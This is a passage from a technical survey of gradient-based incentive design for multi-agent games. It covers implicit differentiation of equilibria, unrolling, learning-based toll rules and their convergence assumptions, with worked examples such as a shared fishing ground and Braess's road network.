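| 1 | 4.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.25 | −0.375 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 2.81 | −0.375 | −0.313 |
| 5 | 3.09 | 2.81 | −0.344 | −0.313 |

In the first step, the projection holds agent 2 at zero, so its derivative stays at zero, while agent 1 responds as if agent 2 were fixed. Later steps include the agents' reactions to each other, and both derivatives approach −1/3. If A and B were the same at every step, the recursion would produce the series B + AB + A²B + …, which converges to (I − A)^(−1)·B when the powers of A shrink to zero. Each successive term adds another round of reactions. For each agent, the series is −1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 + …, which sums to −1/3.

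In general A_k and B_k change from step to step, so convergence needs an argument. Let S be the implicit answer, which satisfies S = AS + B, and let E_k be the difference between dz^k/dλ and S. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

E_(k+1) = A_k·E_k + (A_k − A)·S + (B_k − B).

When F is strongly monotone and r is small enough, a projection step multiplies the distance between any two points by at most some q below 1. The matrix A_k therefore multiplies the length of any vector by at most q. As z^k approaches z*, the last two terms go to zero, provided h has continuous derivatives at z*. Each step thus multiplies the old error by at most q and adds terms that go to zero, so the error goes to zero.

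### Reverse mode and the cost of each method

The planner rarely needs dz*/dλ itself. The hypergradient contains only the product

(∂L/∂z)·(I − A)^(−1)·B,

and the order of multiplication makes a large difference to the cost. Working from the right, the planner solves a linear system for every column of B, one for each incentive. Working from the left, it solves a single system,

w·(I − A) = ∂L/∂z,

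for one row of numbers w, and then computes w·B. This is reverse mode, and neural network training uses the same idea under the name backpropagation.

In the fishing ground at a toll of zero, the first factor for welfare is (−4, −4) and the solution is w = (−8/3, −8/3). Multiplying w by B gives 8/3, the slope found earlier. If the planner charged each agent a separate toll, B would be [[−1/2, 0], [0, −1/2]], and the same w would give a slope of 4/3 for each toll. With 10,000 actions and 10,000 tolls, w has 10,000 entries, while the full table of sensitivities has 100 million.

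The linear solve can be fast if it reuses calculations from finding the solution. Amos and Kolter's solver factorises a matrix while it looks for the solution, and the derivative requires almost the same matrix. Factorising takes time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, but reusing the factors takes time proportional only to the square, so computing the derivatives adds almost no time.

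Unrolling can also run in reverse, starting from ∂L/∂z at the last step and working back to the first, multiplying by A_k and adding up the contributions of the B_k. The computer must store every step, so memory grows with the number of steps. In the fishing ground with 100 agents, each step removes only about 2% of the error, so reducing it to a millionth of its initial size takes about 700 steps. Unrolling stores all 700 and differentiates a projection at each one, while implicit differentiation needs only one projection derivative and the solution of one system of 100 equations. If a system is too large to factorise, the computer can repeatedly replace w by w·A + ∂L/∂z, which converges to the same w under the conditions above without storing earlier iterates.

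Unrolling forwards needs no record either, but it carries the whole sensitivity table from step to step, which is fine for a single toll. If the solver stops early, unrolling still gives the exact derivative of the point the solver returned, whereas the implicit formula assumes that z* is an equilibrium.

### A game solver inside a neural network

Amos and Kolter put an optimisation problem inside a neural network, and Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, put a game there instead. They consider two players, where one's gain is the other's loss, and want to infer the payoffs from the players' observed actions. To do this, they need the derivative of equilibrium play with respect to the payoffs. A planner needs the same derivative when its incentives alter payoffs.

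The method differentiates a quantal response equilibrium rather than a Nash equilibrium. A game with a finite list of actions may have several Nash equilibria, and a tiny change in a payoff can make the players' strategies jump. In a quantal response equilibrium, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff, so better actions are more likely but every action has a positive probability. This is equivalent to adding a reward for randomising to each player's payoff, and it makes the equilibrium unique and smooth.

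Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the second wins 1 from the first if the coins match and pays 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. If the second player's prize for two heads rises by a small amount ε, with no change in what the first player pays, differentiating the equilibrium conditions shows that the first player's probability of heads falls by ε/8. The second player's probability doesn't change to first order, because the larger prize and the first player's lower probability of heads cancel out.

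Ling and colleagues find the equilibrium with Newton's method and reuse its matrix to compute the derivative. Solving one linear system gives the gradient of a loss with respect to every payoff in the game. They extend the method to games with several moves by writing strategies in sequence form. In poker with a 13-card deck and one card per player, a player has 2^26 complete plans, about 67 million, but the sequence form describes a strategy with 52 numbers. In tests on simulated play, they used the players' bets to estimate how a four-card deck was stacked, and a defender's actions alone to estimate the value of two targets.

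The restriction to two-player zero-sum games excludes most incentive design problems. For example, drivers on a toll road aren't playing a zero-sum game with one another.

### Any game that is a variational inequality

Li and colleagues removed that restriction in their 2020 paper. They treat the solution of a VI as a layer in a larger computation, which allows any number of agents with any mixture of interests. Their theory makes four assumptions:

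1. F is continuously differentiable, and monotone for every λ.
2. The action set is bounded and polyhedral, meaning that linear constraints define it.
3. The projection is a continuously differentiable function of the point and of λ.
4. F is co-coercive, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ c|F(x) − F(y)|² for some c > 0.

If F is co-coercive with constant c, the projection method converges for any step size r below 2c, even when F isn't strictly monotone. In the fishing-ground example, c is 1/3, so the method converges for r < 2/3, the same limit that Dafermos's test gives. The third assumption can hold only locally, because the projection onto a set with edges has kinks where a constraint starts to bind.

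Li and colleagues find the equilibrium by starting with projection steps and then switching to Newton's method, which subtracts (I − A)^(−1)·(z − h(z, λ)) from the current point. Implicit differentiation uses the same matrix. This combination converged faster than a traffic-specific algorithm at all four demand levels tested in a simulated city with two ring roads.

By their equivalence theorem, the unrolled derivative converges to the implicit one if r is small enough for the matrix I − rJ to shorten every vector and F is strongly monotone near the equilibrium. They recommend implicit differentiation in that case because it takes less computation. Without strong monotonicity, I − A may have no inverse. They argue that unrolling still works and needs only monotonicity, which is enough for the projection method to converge.

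Monotonicity of F is not enough for the projection method to work. In a published report, a referee for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted Li and colleagues' paper, gave the xy game as a counterexample, since F is monotone there but the method fails. The referee suggested unrolling the extragradient method instead. The paper's fourth assumption excludes this game, although its introduction still says that monotonicity is enough.

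Even co-coercivity doesn't guarantee that the derivatives converge, as Josefsson and Patriksson's bridge network shows. When the variables are the traffic on its four routes, F is co-coercive but not strictly monotone, and I − A has no inverse, because shifting drivers among the routes can leave every road's traffic unchanged. Suppose unrolling starts with half a unit of traffic on each route and uses r = 1/2. For a toll on the first road, it gives the correct derivative, −1/2, after one step. If the toll applies only to drivers who take one particular route, the computed sensitivity of that route's traffic is −3/8 after one step, −1/2 after two, and falls by another 1/8 with every further step. It doesn't converge because even the smallest toll empties the route in equilibrium. So unrolling can work where the implicit formula can't be used, but a planner has to check that both the actions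 and the derivatives have converged.

Li and colleagues' first experiment uses a network that Dietrich Braess described in 1968, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer. In Josefsson and Patriksson's version, six units of traffic can take either of two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10 minutes per unit of traffic, and a wide road, which takes 50 minutes plus 1 per unit. Traffic splits evenly, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. A connecting road lets drivers use both narrow roads. If it takes 23 minutes when empty, nobody gains by using it. If the city improves it so that it takes 10 minutes plus 1 per unit, two units of traffic use it, the narrow roads carry 4 units each, and every trip takes 92 minutes. Between these two cases, each minute cut from the connecting road's empty travel time adds about 0.7 minutes to every trip.

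Li and colleagues computed the gradient of total travel time with respect to the connecting road's capacity, using a standard formula for how travel times rise with traffic. Implicit differentiation, unrolling, and solving again with 5% more capacity all gave the same values. When demand is neither very low nor very high, the gradient is positive, meaning that extra capacity increases total travel time. To deal with routes that aren't unique, they applied the implicit formula to the traffic on each road, but unrolled the version of the problem that uses the traffic on each route.

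Li and colleagues' second experiment designs tolls for a simulated city with districts along a line, where people choose between driving and public transport. The planner wants to minimise total travel time without raising the cost of crowding on public transport by more than 15%. It doesn't know how much travellers care about money and crowding, so it first estimates these weights from observed traffic, also by gradient descent. They ran the estimation four times with different starting guesses and step sizes, and tested the resulting tolls on travellers with the true payoffs.

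| Payoffs behind the toll | Weight on money | Cut in travel time | Rise in crowding cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True payoffs | 1 | 10.21% | 15% |
| Run a | 0.914 | 11.05% | 16.47% |
| Run b | 0.293 | 25.79% | 54.27% |
| Run c | 0.014 | 31.38% | 261.48% |
| Run d | 1.250 | 8.38% | 11.95% |

Runs b and c save more because they exceed the crowding limit. The weight drivers place on money probably explains much of this pattern. A planner that underestimates this weight expects tolls to deter few drivers, so it sets them too high, and far more people switch to public transport than it expected. Even exact gradients would give a bad toll in run c, because they are gradients of the wrong game. Run a had the smallest error in fitting the observed traffic, so a planner could have identified it as the best run without knowing the true game.

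Another referee fairly objected that the test problems were all congestion games and were small enough for a general-purpose solver. The experiments confirm that the derivatives are correct, but they don't show that the method works on large problems or other kinds of games.

### Several equilibria and larger problems

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria*, tested gradients on different games and with many more incentives. They skip the projection and differentiate all the agents' KKT conditions together. The two-road example from the previous section is small enough to do this by hand. Let a and b be the thousands of drivers on roads A and B, and p the cost of a trip in minutes. With a toll on A worth τ minutes, the equilibrium conditions are

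5 + 2a + b + τ = p, 19 + b = p, and a + b = 10.

Differentiating with respect to τ gives 2a′ + b′ + 1 = p′, b′ = p′ and a′ + b′ = 0, so a′ = −1/2, b′ = 1/2 and p′ = 1/2. Each extra minute of toll moves 500 drivers to road B and adds half a minute to the combined travel time and toll of every trip. If the equilibrium is unique and this linear system's matrix is invertible, the solution is the correct derivative.

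Wang and colleagues also consider games with several equilibria, where the agents reach one at random. A planner that assumes the best or the worst outcome can do badly. In a simplified version of their example, each of three incentives leads to three equally likely equilibria. The first incentive gives the planner 90, 0 or −90, the second always gives 0, and the third gives 89, 89 or −1. The optimistic planner picks the first incentive and the pessimistic one picks the second, but both of these average 0, while the third averages 59.

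To improve the average by gradient steps, the planner samples an equilibrium, differentiates it as if it were the only one, and adjusts the incentive accordingly. Wang and colleagues prove that this gives the right gradient on average if the matrix has an inverse at the sampled equilibrium and small changes in λ don't alter the probability of reaching it. If the second condition fails, the average can be wrong. The modified fishing ground, for example, has equilibria at (2.4, 2.4), (6, 0) and (0, 6). With a toll t, total use is 0.4(12 − t) in the even equilibrium and 0.5(12 − t) in each lopsided one. If the even equilibrium occurs half the time whatever the toll, expected use falls by 0.45 per unit of toll, and sampling gives this figure on average. If it instead occurs half the time at a toll of zero and becomes five percentage points less likely with each unit of toll, expected use at a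 toll of zero falls by only 0.39 per unit, but sampling still gives 0.45 on average.

For cases where the probabilities change, they define an equilibrium flow, a velocity v that describes how the probability density of equilibria, ρ, moves as the incentive changes:

∂ρ/∂λ = −∇·(ρv).

The same equation describes a fluid whose total mass stays constant. Using v in place of dz*/dλ gives the correct gradient, but the planner usually doesn't know ρ. A flow also can't carry probability between isolated equilibria, because no equilibria lie between them, so it doesn't help in the fishing ground. When the matrix has no inverse, they use an approximate solution of the linear system and hypothesize that it is close enough.

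They tested the method on three problems: subsidies for three players with 10 actions each (3,000 incentives to set), reimbursements for five defenders guarding 50 targets (250 incentives), and insurance contracts for 10 customers exposed to cyberattacks (20 incentives). In all three, gradient steps gave the planner a higher payoff than two general-purpose optimisers and a commercial solver applied to the problem as an MPEC. With 3,000 or 250 incentives, the alternatives barely improved on offering no incentives, and the MPEC solver did not finish within a day, while the gradient method took about an hour. With 20 incentives, the MPEC solver and one of the general-purpose optimisers made some progress.

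The comparison with the MPEC solver isn't quite fair, because the solver had to assume the equilibrium that was best for the planner, whereas the gradient method sampled equilibria from the algorithm that produced them. The timings are more informative. Computing the derivative took less time than finding the equilibrium in all three problems, even though Wang and colleagues computed the full table of sensitivities. Reverse mode would have replaced the table's 3,000 columns in the subsidy problem with a single linear solve.

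## What if the planner does not know the payoffs or cannot wait for equilibrium?

To compute the exact hypergradient, a planner needs the Jacobian J of the pseudo-gradient, whose entries are second derivatives of the agents' private costs, and the equilibrium at the current incentive. A city that sets tolls rarely has either, because it can't see how each driver weighs money against time, and drivers need time to settle into new routes after every change. Several methods relax one or both requirements, as long as payoffs are smooth.

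### Changing the incentive while the agents adjust

A common shortcut is to let the agents adjust for a few rounds and differentiate through only those rounds, but this can lead to the wrong incentive. Suppose the planner of the fishing ground wants to maximise revenue, t·Q, and differentiates through a single round of best responses. In that round each agent cuts its use by 1/2 per unit of toll, so the planner computes a slope of Q − t. With the agents in equilibrium, this slope is zero at a toll of 4.8, which raises 23.04, but the best toll is 6, which raises 24.

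Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, also let the agents take only one step at a time, but they keep the full implicit formula and evaluate it at the agents' current actions. In round k the agents take one step from z_k to z_(k+1) under the incentive λ_k, and then the planner sets

λ_(k+1) = λ_k − b_k·[∂L/∂λ − (∂L/∂z)·J^(−1)·∂F/∂λ],

with everything in the brackets taken at z_(k+1) and λ_k. The agents' steps follow mirror descent, a family of methods that includes the projection method. The planner's estimate is biased while the agents are out of equilibrium. But if actions and incentives both settle down, the agents must be in equilibrium, and the estimate is then exact.

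In the fishing ground J is the same everywhere, so the estimated sensitivity is −1/3 from the start and only Q is out of date. Suppose the agents start in equilibrium at a toll of zero. In each round they switch to their best responses, and the planner moves the toll by half the estimated slope of welfare. Over five steps the toll rises from 0 to 1.33, 1.78, 2.37, 2.49 and then 2.77. Five steps with the exact hypergradient would reach 2.84, but the planner would have to solve for an equilibrium before each one.

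To prove convergence, Liu and colleagues assume that the equilibrium is strongly stable, meaning that from any other point, the agents' payoff slopes lead back towards it by a margin that grows with the distance. This makes the equilibrium unique. They also assume that the planner's loss in equilibrium is a strongly convex function of λ. The agents may see their payoffs with random noise that has zero mean and bounded variance. If the agents' steps shrink like k^(−2/3) and the planner's like 1/k, the expected squared errors in both the actions and the incentive are at most a constant times k^(−2/3). Cutting that bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many rounds.

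Their step-size conditions cap b in b_k = b/(k + 1) but set no minimum, and a small b slows convergence. In the fishing ground, even if the agents were always in equilibrium, the toll's squared error would shrink like k^(−16b/9), which is only about k^(−0.18) for b = 0.1.

The bound is weaker when agents choose probabilities or shares that add up to one. Each agent then multiplies its current shares by exponentials of the payoffs and rescales them. A share close to zero recovers slowly, so the planner estimates that it barely responds to incentives. Liu and colleagues therefore mix a small, shrinking uniform share into every strategy. The error bound after k rounds becomes O(k^(−2/7)), and cutting it to a tenth takes about 3,200 times as many rounds.

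Their first experiment sets a separate emission tax for each of 100 firms that sell in the same market. The method took 813 steps and 2.1 seconds. Solving for the equilibrium at each step took 626 steps and 11.3 seconds with implicit differentiation, and 519 steps and 71.6 seconds with unrolling. The second experiment sets tolls on 20 roads of the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case in transport research. Without the uniform share, the algorithm failed after a few steps.

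This method removes the wait for equilibrium, but the planner still has to know J.

### Charging each agent for its effect on the others

Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents*, avoid second derivatives altogether. Let Φ(z) be the social cost of the agents' actions, f_i agent i's own cost before any incentive, and p_i a charge per unit of its action. The agent's externality is the part of its marginal effect on social cost that it doesn't bear itself:

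e_i(z) = ∂Φ/∂z_i − ∂f_i/∂z_i.

In each round the planner moves every charge part of the way towards the current externality, while the agents keep learning:

p_(k+1) = (1 − b_k)·p_k + b_k·e(z_k),
z_(k+1) = (1 − a_k)·z_k + a_k·R(z_k, p_k).

Here R can be any learning rule that comes to rest exactly at the equilibrium, such as best-response updates. The planner doesn't need to know which rule the agents use.

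In the fishing ground, social cost is −Q(12 − Q), and agent 1's externality is x2, the loss that one more unit of its use causes agent 2. The toll therefore moves towards the amount the other agent takes. In the table, the agents start at the equilibrium without a toll. Each round, they move halfway to their best responses, and the planner moves the toll a fifth of the way to the externality.

| Round | Use per agent | Toll | Welfare |
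|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 32.00 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 32.00 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 1.44 | 33.44 |
| 3 | 3.59 | 1.91 | 34.61 |
| 5 | 3.29 | 2.48 | 35.66 |
| 10 | 3.05 | 2.92 | 35.99 |
| 15 | 3.01 | 2.99 | 36.00 |

The toll approaches 3, the best toll. If Φ is convex, the rule can't settle anywhere worse. Once the charges stop changing, p_i = e_i, so agent i's marginal cost including the charge is ∂f_i/∂z_i + e_i, which equals ∂Φ/∂z_i. The agents' variational inequality is then the condition for minimising Φ, and convexity makes their equilibrium the social optimum.

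Maheshwari and colleagues assume that Φ is strictly convex, which makes the final charges unique. In the fishing ground, Φ isn't strictly convex because it depends only on total use. If each agent has its own toll, the tolls can end up at any pair that adds up to 6. With tolls of 2 and 4, for example, the agents use 4 and 2. Total use is 6 for every such pair, so all of these tolls are optimal.

They also assume that every set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium. Strong monotonicity of F would guarantee this. According to the paper, it is enough for each agent's cost to be strongly convex in its own action and have a gradient with a limited rate of change, but the modified fishing ground meets both conditions and has three equilibria.

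Their convergence theorem gives no rate. It assumes that the charges would converge if the agents were always in equilibrium, and that actions and charges stay bounded. They check these conditions for two classes of games rather than running simulations. In games with quadratic costs where each agent responds to a weighted sum of the others' actions, the rule converges from any starting point if the Jacobian is symmetric and positive definite. In road networks, it converges if the tolls start close enough to the optimum and drivers use every cheapest route at the optimum.

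The planner needs only first derivatives of costs at the current actions, and sometimes less. On a road, the externality is the number of drivers times the extra travel time that one more driver causes, so the planner needs only traffic counts and the road's travel-time curve. If a household's private cost of using electricity depends only on its own consumption, that cost cancels out, and e_i is then the household's marginal effect on the public cost of the grid.

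The rule can also keep improving the tolls where a gradient method gets stuck. In a counterexample from the paper, one unit of traffic chooses between two roads, and the travel time on each road equals its traffic. An even split gives a total travel time of 1/2. With tolls of 2 and 0, everyone takes the second road and total travel time is 1. A small change in either toll changes nobody's route, so the hypergradient is zero and a planner using the gradient method stops. The externalities there are 0 and 1. Moving the tolls halfway towards those values gives 1 and 0.5, which brings a quarter of the drivers back to the first road. The next update makes both tolls 0.625 and the split even. Total travel time isn't a convex function of the tolls in this example, which violates Liu and colleagues' assumption.

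### Using the gradient of social cost alone

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, drop the agents' costs from the update entirely. If the planner can observe equilibria, it changes the charges at the rate

dp/ds = ∇Φ(z*(p)),

where s is time. An agent whose action raises social cost at the margin faces a rising charge, and an agent whose action lowers social cost faces a falling one.

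The proof that this reduces social cost takes a few lines. Away from the edges of the action sets, the equilibrium sensitivity is −J^(−1)·∂F/∂p. A payment of p_i·z_i adds exactly p_i to agent i's marginal cost, so ∂F/∂p is the identity matrix and dz*/dp = −J^(−1). Write g for ∇Φ(z*). By the chain rule, social cost changes at the rate

dΦ/ds = g·(dz*/dp)·g = −g·J^(−1)·g.

Let v = J^(−1)·g, so that g = J·v. The rate becomes −v·J·v, which is at most −μ|v|² because F is strongly monotone. So social cost falls until g is zero. The planner doesn't use J and only has to know that F is strongly monotone.

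Equating dz*/dp with −J^(−1) requires a separate charge for each agent, proportional to its action. With a single charge for everyone, the planner can move the charge in the wrong direction. Suppose two agents don't affect each other's costs, and each unit of a common charge makes agent 1 cut its action by 1 and agent 2 by 0.1. One more unit of agent 1's action raises social cost by 1, and one more unit of agent 2's lowers it by 2. Raising the charge changes social cost by −1 + 0.2 = −0.8 per unit, so the planner should raise it. A planner that followed the sum of the two gradients, 1 − 2 = −1, would lower it.

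If the agents are always at an equilibrium away from the edges, the social-gradient rule and the externality rule push the charges in the same direction, because p_i then equals −∂f_i/∂z_i and so e_i − p_i equals ∂Φ/∂z_i. In the fishing ground, both rules change the toll at the rate 4 − 4t/3, which is zero at t = 3.

They differ when a constraint binds. In the two-road example, the number of drivers is fixed, and at the even split one more driver on either road raises total travel time by 1, so the social gradient is (1, 1). The planner would therefore raise both tolls forever without moving any traffic, whereas the externality rule stops at tolls of 1/2. Vasileiou and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming the social optimum lies inside the action set. They also assume Φ is strongly convex.

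If the agents are still learning, the planner uses their current actions:

p_(k+1) = p_k + b_k·∇Φ(z_k).

The method skips any update that would take p outside a known safe set of charges. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that actions and charges converge to the social optimum from any start in this set, again without giving a convergence rate. The set's boundary depends on the agents' costs, which is a weakness in a method meant for planners who don't know those costs. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that a cautious estimate of a region containing the best charges partly solves this problem.

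The experiments tested the rule on a network of five agents with quadratic costs and on a game between two coupled oscillators, where costs depend on the cosines of the actions. In both, social cost was half the squared distance from a target. In the network game, the charges converged from 100 random starting points, whether the agents moved towards the equilibrium or towards their best responses. The results agree with the theorems, but both games were small and satisfied all the assumptions. The paper does not compare the rule with other methods.

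### Why the planner has to move slowly

A planner that moves as fast as the agents reacts to behaviour that doesn't yet reflect its latest changes. Suppose the agents in the fishing ground again start at 4 units each and move halfway to their best responses every round, and the planner applies the social-gradient rule with b = 1. The toll goes 0, 4, 8, 8, 3, −3.25, and the swings keep growing. The planner raises the toll from 4 to 8 because the agents have not yet responded to the toll of 4. If they were always in equilibrium, the toll would go 0, 4, 2.67, 3.11 and settle at 3 under the same rule. With b = 0.1, the rule also works for the slow agents, and the toll reaches 2.93 after 20 rounds. In this game the externality rule converges even with b = 1, since each new toll lies between the old toll and the current externality.

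The convergence proofs for both rules require b_k/a_k, the planner's step relative to the agents', to shrink to zero. The charges then change slowly enough for the agents to approach the equilibrium for the current charges, and the planner's updates behave almost as if the agents were always in equilibrium. Each sequence of steps must also have an infinite sum, so that neither side stops early, and a finite sum of squares. For example, a_k = k^(−0.6) and b_k = k^(−0.9) satisfy these conditions. The two steps are equal in round 1, and by round 1,000 the planner's is about an eighth of the agents'.

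Liu and colleagues' step sizes have the same property. In their Sioux Falls experiment, they also tried making the agents' steps shrink faster than the planner's, which converged more slowly and less steadily than the steps in their theorem. But a planner can also be too slow. When Vasileiou and colleagues varied the separation in the oscillator game, too little separation made the planner respond to out-of-date behaviour, and too much left the charges further from the optimum after the same number of rounds.

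### Agents that plan ahead

In *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, Wei, Han and Fu (2026) consider agents that each solve their own Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, an agent moves between states and earns rewards, and its actions affect which state comes next. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The planner can add payments for particular actions in particular states. The agents don't affect one another, but the planner's reward depends on what they all do together.

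An agent may have several optimal policies, so the planner can't differentiate a single response. Wei and colleagues turn the agents' optimality into a constraint instead. Let V_i be the expected reward of agent i's policy, including payments, and V_i* the highest it could get. The constraint is q ≥ 0, where

q = Σ_i (V_i − V_i*).

Since no agent can do better than V_i*, q is at most zero, and it equals zero only when every policy is optimal. Let u be the planner's objective, its own expected reward minus the weighted cost of the payments. Each update changes the payments and the policies together by

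ξ·(∇u + m·∇q), with m = max(η − ∇u·∇q/|∇q|², 0),

where ξ is the step size and η a positive constant. This choice of m ensures that q rises to first order by at least ξη|∇q|², so the policies move towards optimality while the planner improves its objective.

This requires no second derivatives, but the planner has to know every agent's MDP and solve it at each step. This is because the derivative of q with respect to a payment is the difference between how often the agent takes the action under its current policy and how often it would under an optimal one. If an agent has several optimal policies, the planner assumes the agent picks the one the planner prefers.

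Wei and colleagues take their algorithm and its convergence theorem from *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy* (2022), which gives a method for general two-level problems. The theorem bounds a measure that combines the remaining gradient and the constraint violation. The smallest value of this measure over K steps is O(√ξ + √(1/(ξK))), which becomes O(K^(−1/4)) when ξ is proportional to 1/√K.

The theorem has two gaps in this setting. It assumes that q is differentiable at every step, but V_i* has a kink wherever an agent is indifferent between policies, and the best payment in the paper's small example leaves an agent indifferent. The theorem also requires the squared gradient of each agent's reward to be at least a fixed multiple of its shortfall from the optimum. This condition fails for softmax policies, which make an action's probability proportional to an exponential. If an agent picks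 a reward of 1 with probability P and a reward of 0 otherwise, the squared gradient is proportional to P²(1 − P)² and the shortfall is 1 − P, so their ratio goes to zero as P approaches 0 or 1. The constant in Wei and colleagues' proof depends on the policy, so it isn't fixed.

Even a correct guarantee of this type would be weak. Wherever the constraint holds, q is at its maximum, so its gradient is zero if q is differentiable there and no other constraint binds. A zero gradient can't cancel the planner's gradient. *Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which the true solution doesn't satisfy the stationarity conditions of such a reformulation, even though the lower level is strongly convex.

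In the main experiment, two robots cross a 6-by-6 grid. Each earns 10 at its preferred goal and 8 at either of two others, and loses 5 in a fire. The planner earns 10 if both robots end up at the less desired goals, and its objective subtracts a tenth of the payments it offers. All runs started with payments of 2 to each robot.

| Starting policies | Payment to robot 1 | Payment to robot 2 | Planner's objective |
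|---|---|---|---|
| The robots' best responses | 1.62 | 1.82 | 0.07 |
| Best for the planner | 3.23 | 4.36 | 8.94 |
| Favourable to the planner for robot 1 only | 3.23 | 0.51 | 1.75 |

The result depends almost entirely on the starting point. Starting from the robots' actual best responses, the natural choice, gave the planner almost nothing. A planner would need to try several starting points and compare the results.

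Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, use a similar penalty for agents that do affect one another. They assume strong monotonicity and prove that, with n agents, about n²·ε^(−6) gradient evaluations are enough to bring the remaining gradient below ε. The penalty for agent i compares its cost with its equilibrium cost while the other agents play their equilibrium actions. Those actions also depend on the incentive, so holding them fixed when differentiating the penalty gives the same wrong slope in the fishing ground as ignoring the other agent's reaction. Including their response corrects the slope but requires computing part of the sensitivity that the penalty was meant to avoid.

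### Which planners can use which method

| Method | What the planner must know about the agents | Needs a unique equilibrium | Objective can include the incentive itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Second derivatives of their costs | Yes | Yes |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | First derivatives of their costs at current actions | Yes | No |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Their current actions and a safe set of charges | Yes | No |
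| Wei and colleagues | Their full planning problems | No | Yes |

The last column excludes many practical problems. The externality and social-gradient rules both converge to a toll of 3 for the fishing ground, even if the planner wants revenue and should charge 6. They also can't account for a limited subsidy budget, since social cost depends only on what the agents do.

Liu and colleagues suggest two ways to relax the assumption of a unique equilibrium. If the equilibria are isolated and F is strongly monotone near each one, their algorithm can follow whichever equilibrium the agents approach. If the equilibria form a continuous set, the planner can model the agents as randomising slightly, which makes the equilibrium unique. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives an example with one planner and two agents in which standard gradient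 methods may fail because nothing determines which equilibrium the agents choose. Adding a rule that selects one equilibrium for each incentive makes the agents' response well defined.

The planner can also estimate unknown costs. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), it learns the parameters of the agents' costs from their responses while steering them towards target actions. Each agent's cost in this setting depends only on its own action. *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2026) covers agents that interact over time, with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The planner sets incentives for a season, observes a noisy record of what the agents did, and uses it to choose the next season's incentives. In both papers the planner can start without knowing the agents' costs, but it still relies on the agents to respond optimally and reach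 equilibrium in every round.

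## When does the equilibrium respond abruptly although every payoff is smooth?

Even when every payoff is smooth, the equilibrium may not change smoothly with the incentive. It has a kink where an agent reaches the limit of its options. In a game with several equilibria, changing the incentive can also make the agents' current equilibrium disappear, and their behaviour then jumps.

### A toll on one agent

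Suppose the planner of the fishing ground charges the toll to agent 2 only. The slopes of the two payoffs are zero when 2x1 + x2 = 12 and x1 + 2x2 = 12 − t, which gives

x1 = (12 + t)/3 and x2 = (12 − 2t)/3.

As the toll rises, agent 2 cuts back and agent 1 takes half of what agent 2 leaves. At a toll of 6, agent 2 stops fishing. Higher tolls change nothing, because agent 2 can't fish any less and agent 1 doesn't pay the toll.

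| Toll on agent 2 | x1 | x2 | Multiplier on x2 ≥ 0 | dx1/dt | dx2/dt | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1/3 | −2/3 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Below a toll of 6, the constraint x2 ≥ 0 is slack. Above 6, it is active with a positive multiplier. At exactly 6, it is active with a multiplier of zero, so strict complementarity fails and the equilibrium has no derivative there. This game has one such toll, but a game with thousands of constraints can have thousands of such boundaries. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (2026) finds that the planner's objective is typically nonsmooth in games where agents choose combinations of shared resources, and calls the assumption that it is differentiable "unrealistic".

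Whether the planner's objective has a kink depends on what the planner is maximizing. Welfare, Q(12 − Q), has no kink in this example because total use Q falls to its welfare-maximizing level of 6 just as agent 2 drops out. Revenue has a kink at a toll of 6, where its slope jumps from −4 to 0. A planner that starts at a toll of 8 correctly computes a hypergradient of zero, so it never finds the toll of 3, which would bring in revenue of 6.

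Sometimes the best incentive is exactly at a kink. If the planner wants agent 2 to stop fishing but also wants to keep the toll low, it might minimise x2 + t/3. This loss has a slope of −1/3 below a toll of 6 and 1/3 above it, so 6 is the best toll. Gradient descent with a fixed step size doesn't settle there. With a step size of 1/2, a toll that starts at 5.9 moves to 6.07, then back to 5.9, and keeps alternating between the two. Shrinking the steps fixes this, but the slope is still 1/3 in size arbitrarily close to the best toll, so the planner can't use a small gradient to decide when to stop.

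### Why projections have kinks

The projection equation has a kink at the same toll. As Grontas and colleagues describe, a polyhedral action set divides the space around it into regions, and within each region the projection is a linear function plus a constant. The derivative changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions. The fishing ground has four regions, one for each combination of signs of the two coordinates. With r = 1/2, the projection in equilibrium acts on the point z* − F/2, which is (5, 2) at a toll of 3 and (6, −1) at a toll of 8. The point crosses the boundary at (6, 0), when the toll is 6 and agent 2 drops out.

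Every bounded polyhedron with more than one point has such boundaries. At a point in the middle of a face, let n be the direction pointing straight out of the set. A point slightly further out projects back to the starting point, so the projection's directional derivative along n is zero. A point slightly further in projects to itself, so the directional derivative along −n is −n. If the projection were differentiable at the starting point, these two values would be negatives of each other. Li and colleagues' assumption that the projection is continuously differentiable therefore holds only away from the boundaries.

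Strong monotonicity does rule out jumps. Let z be the equilibrium under λ and z′ the equilibrium under λ′, with the same action set. Adding the two variational inequalities and applying strong monotonicity gives

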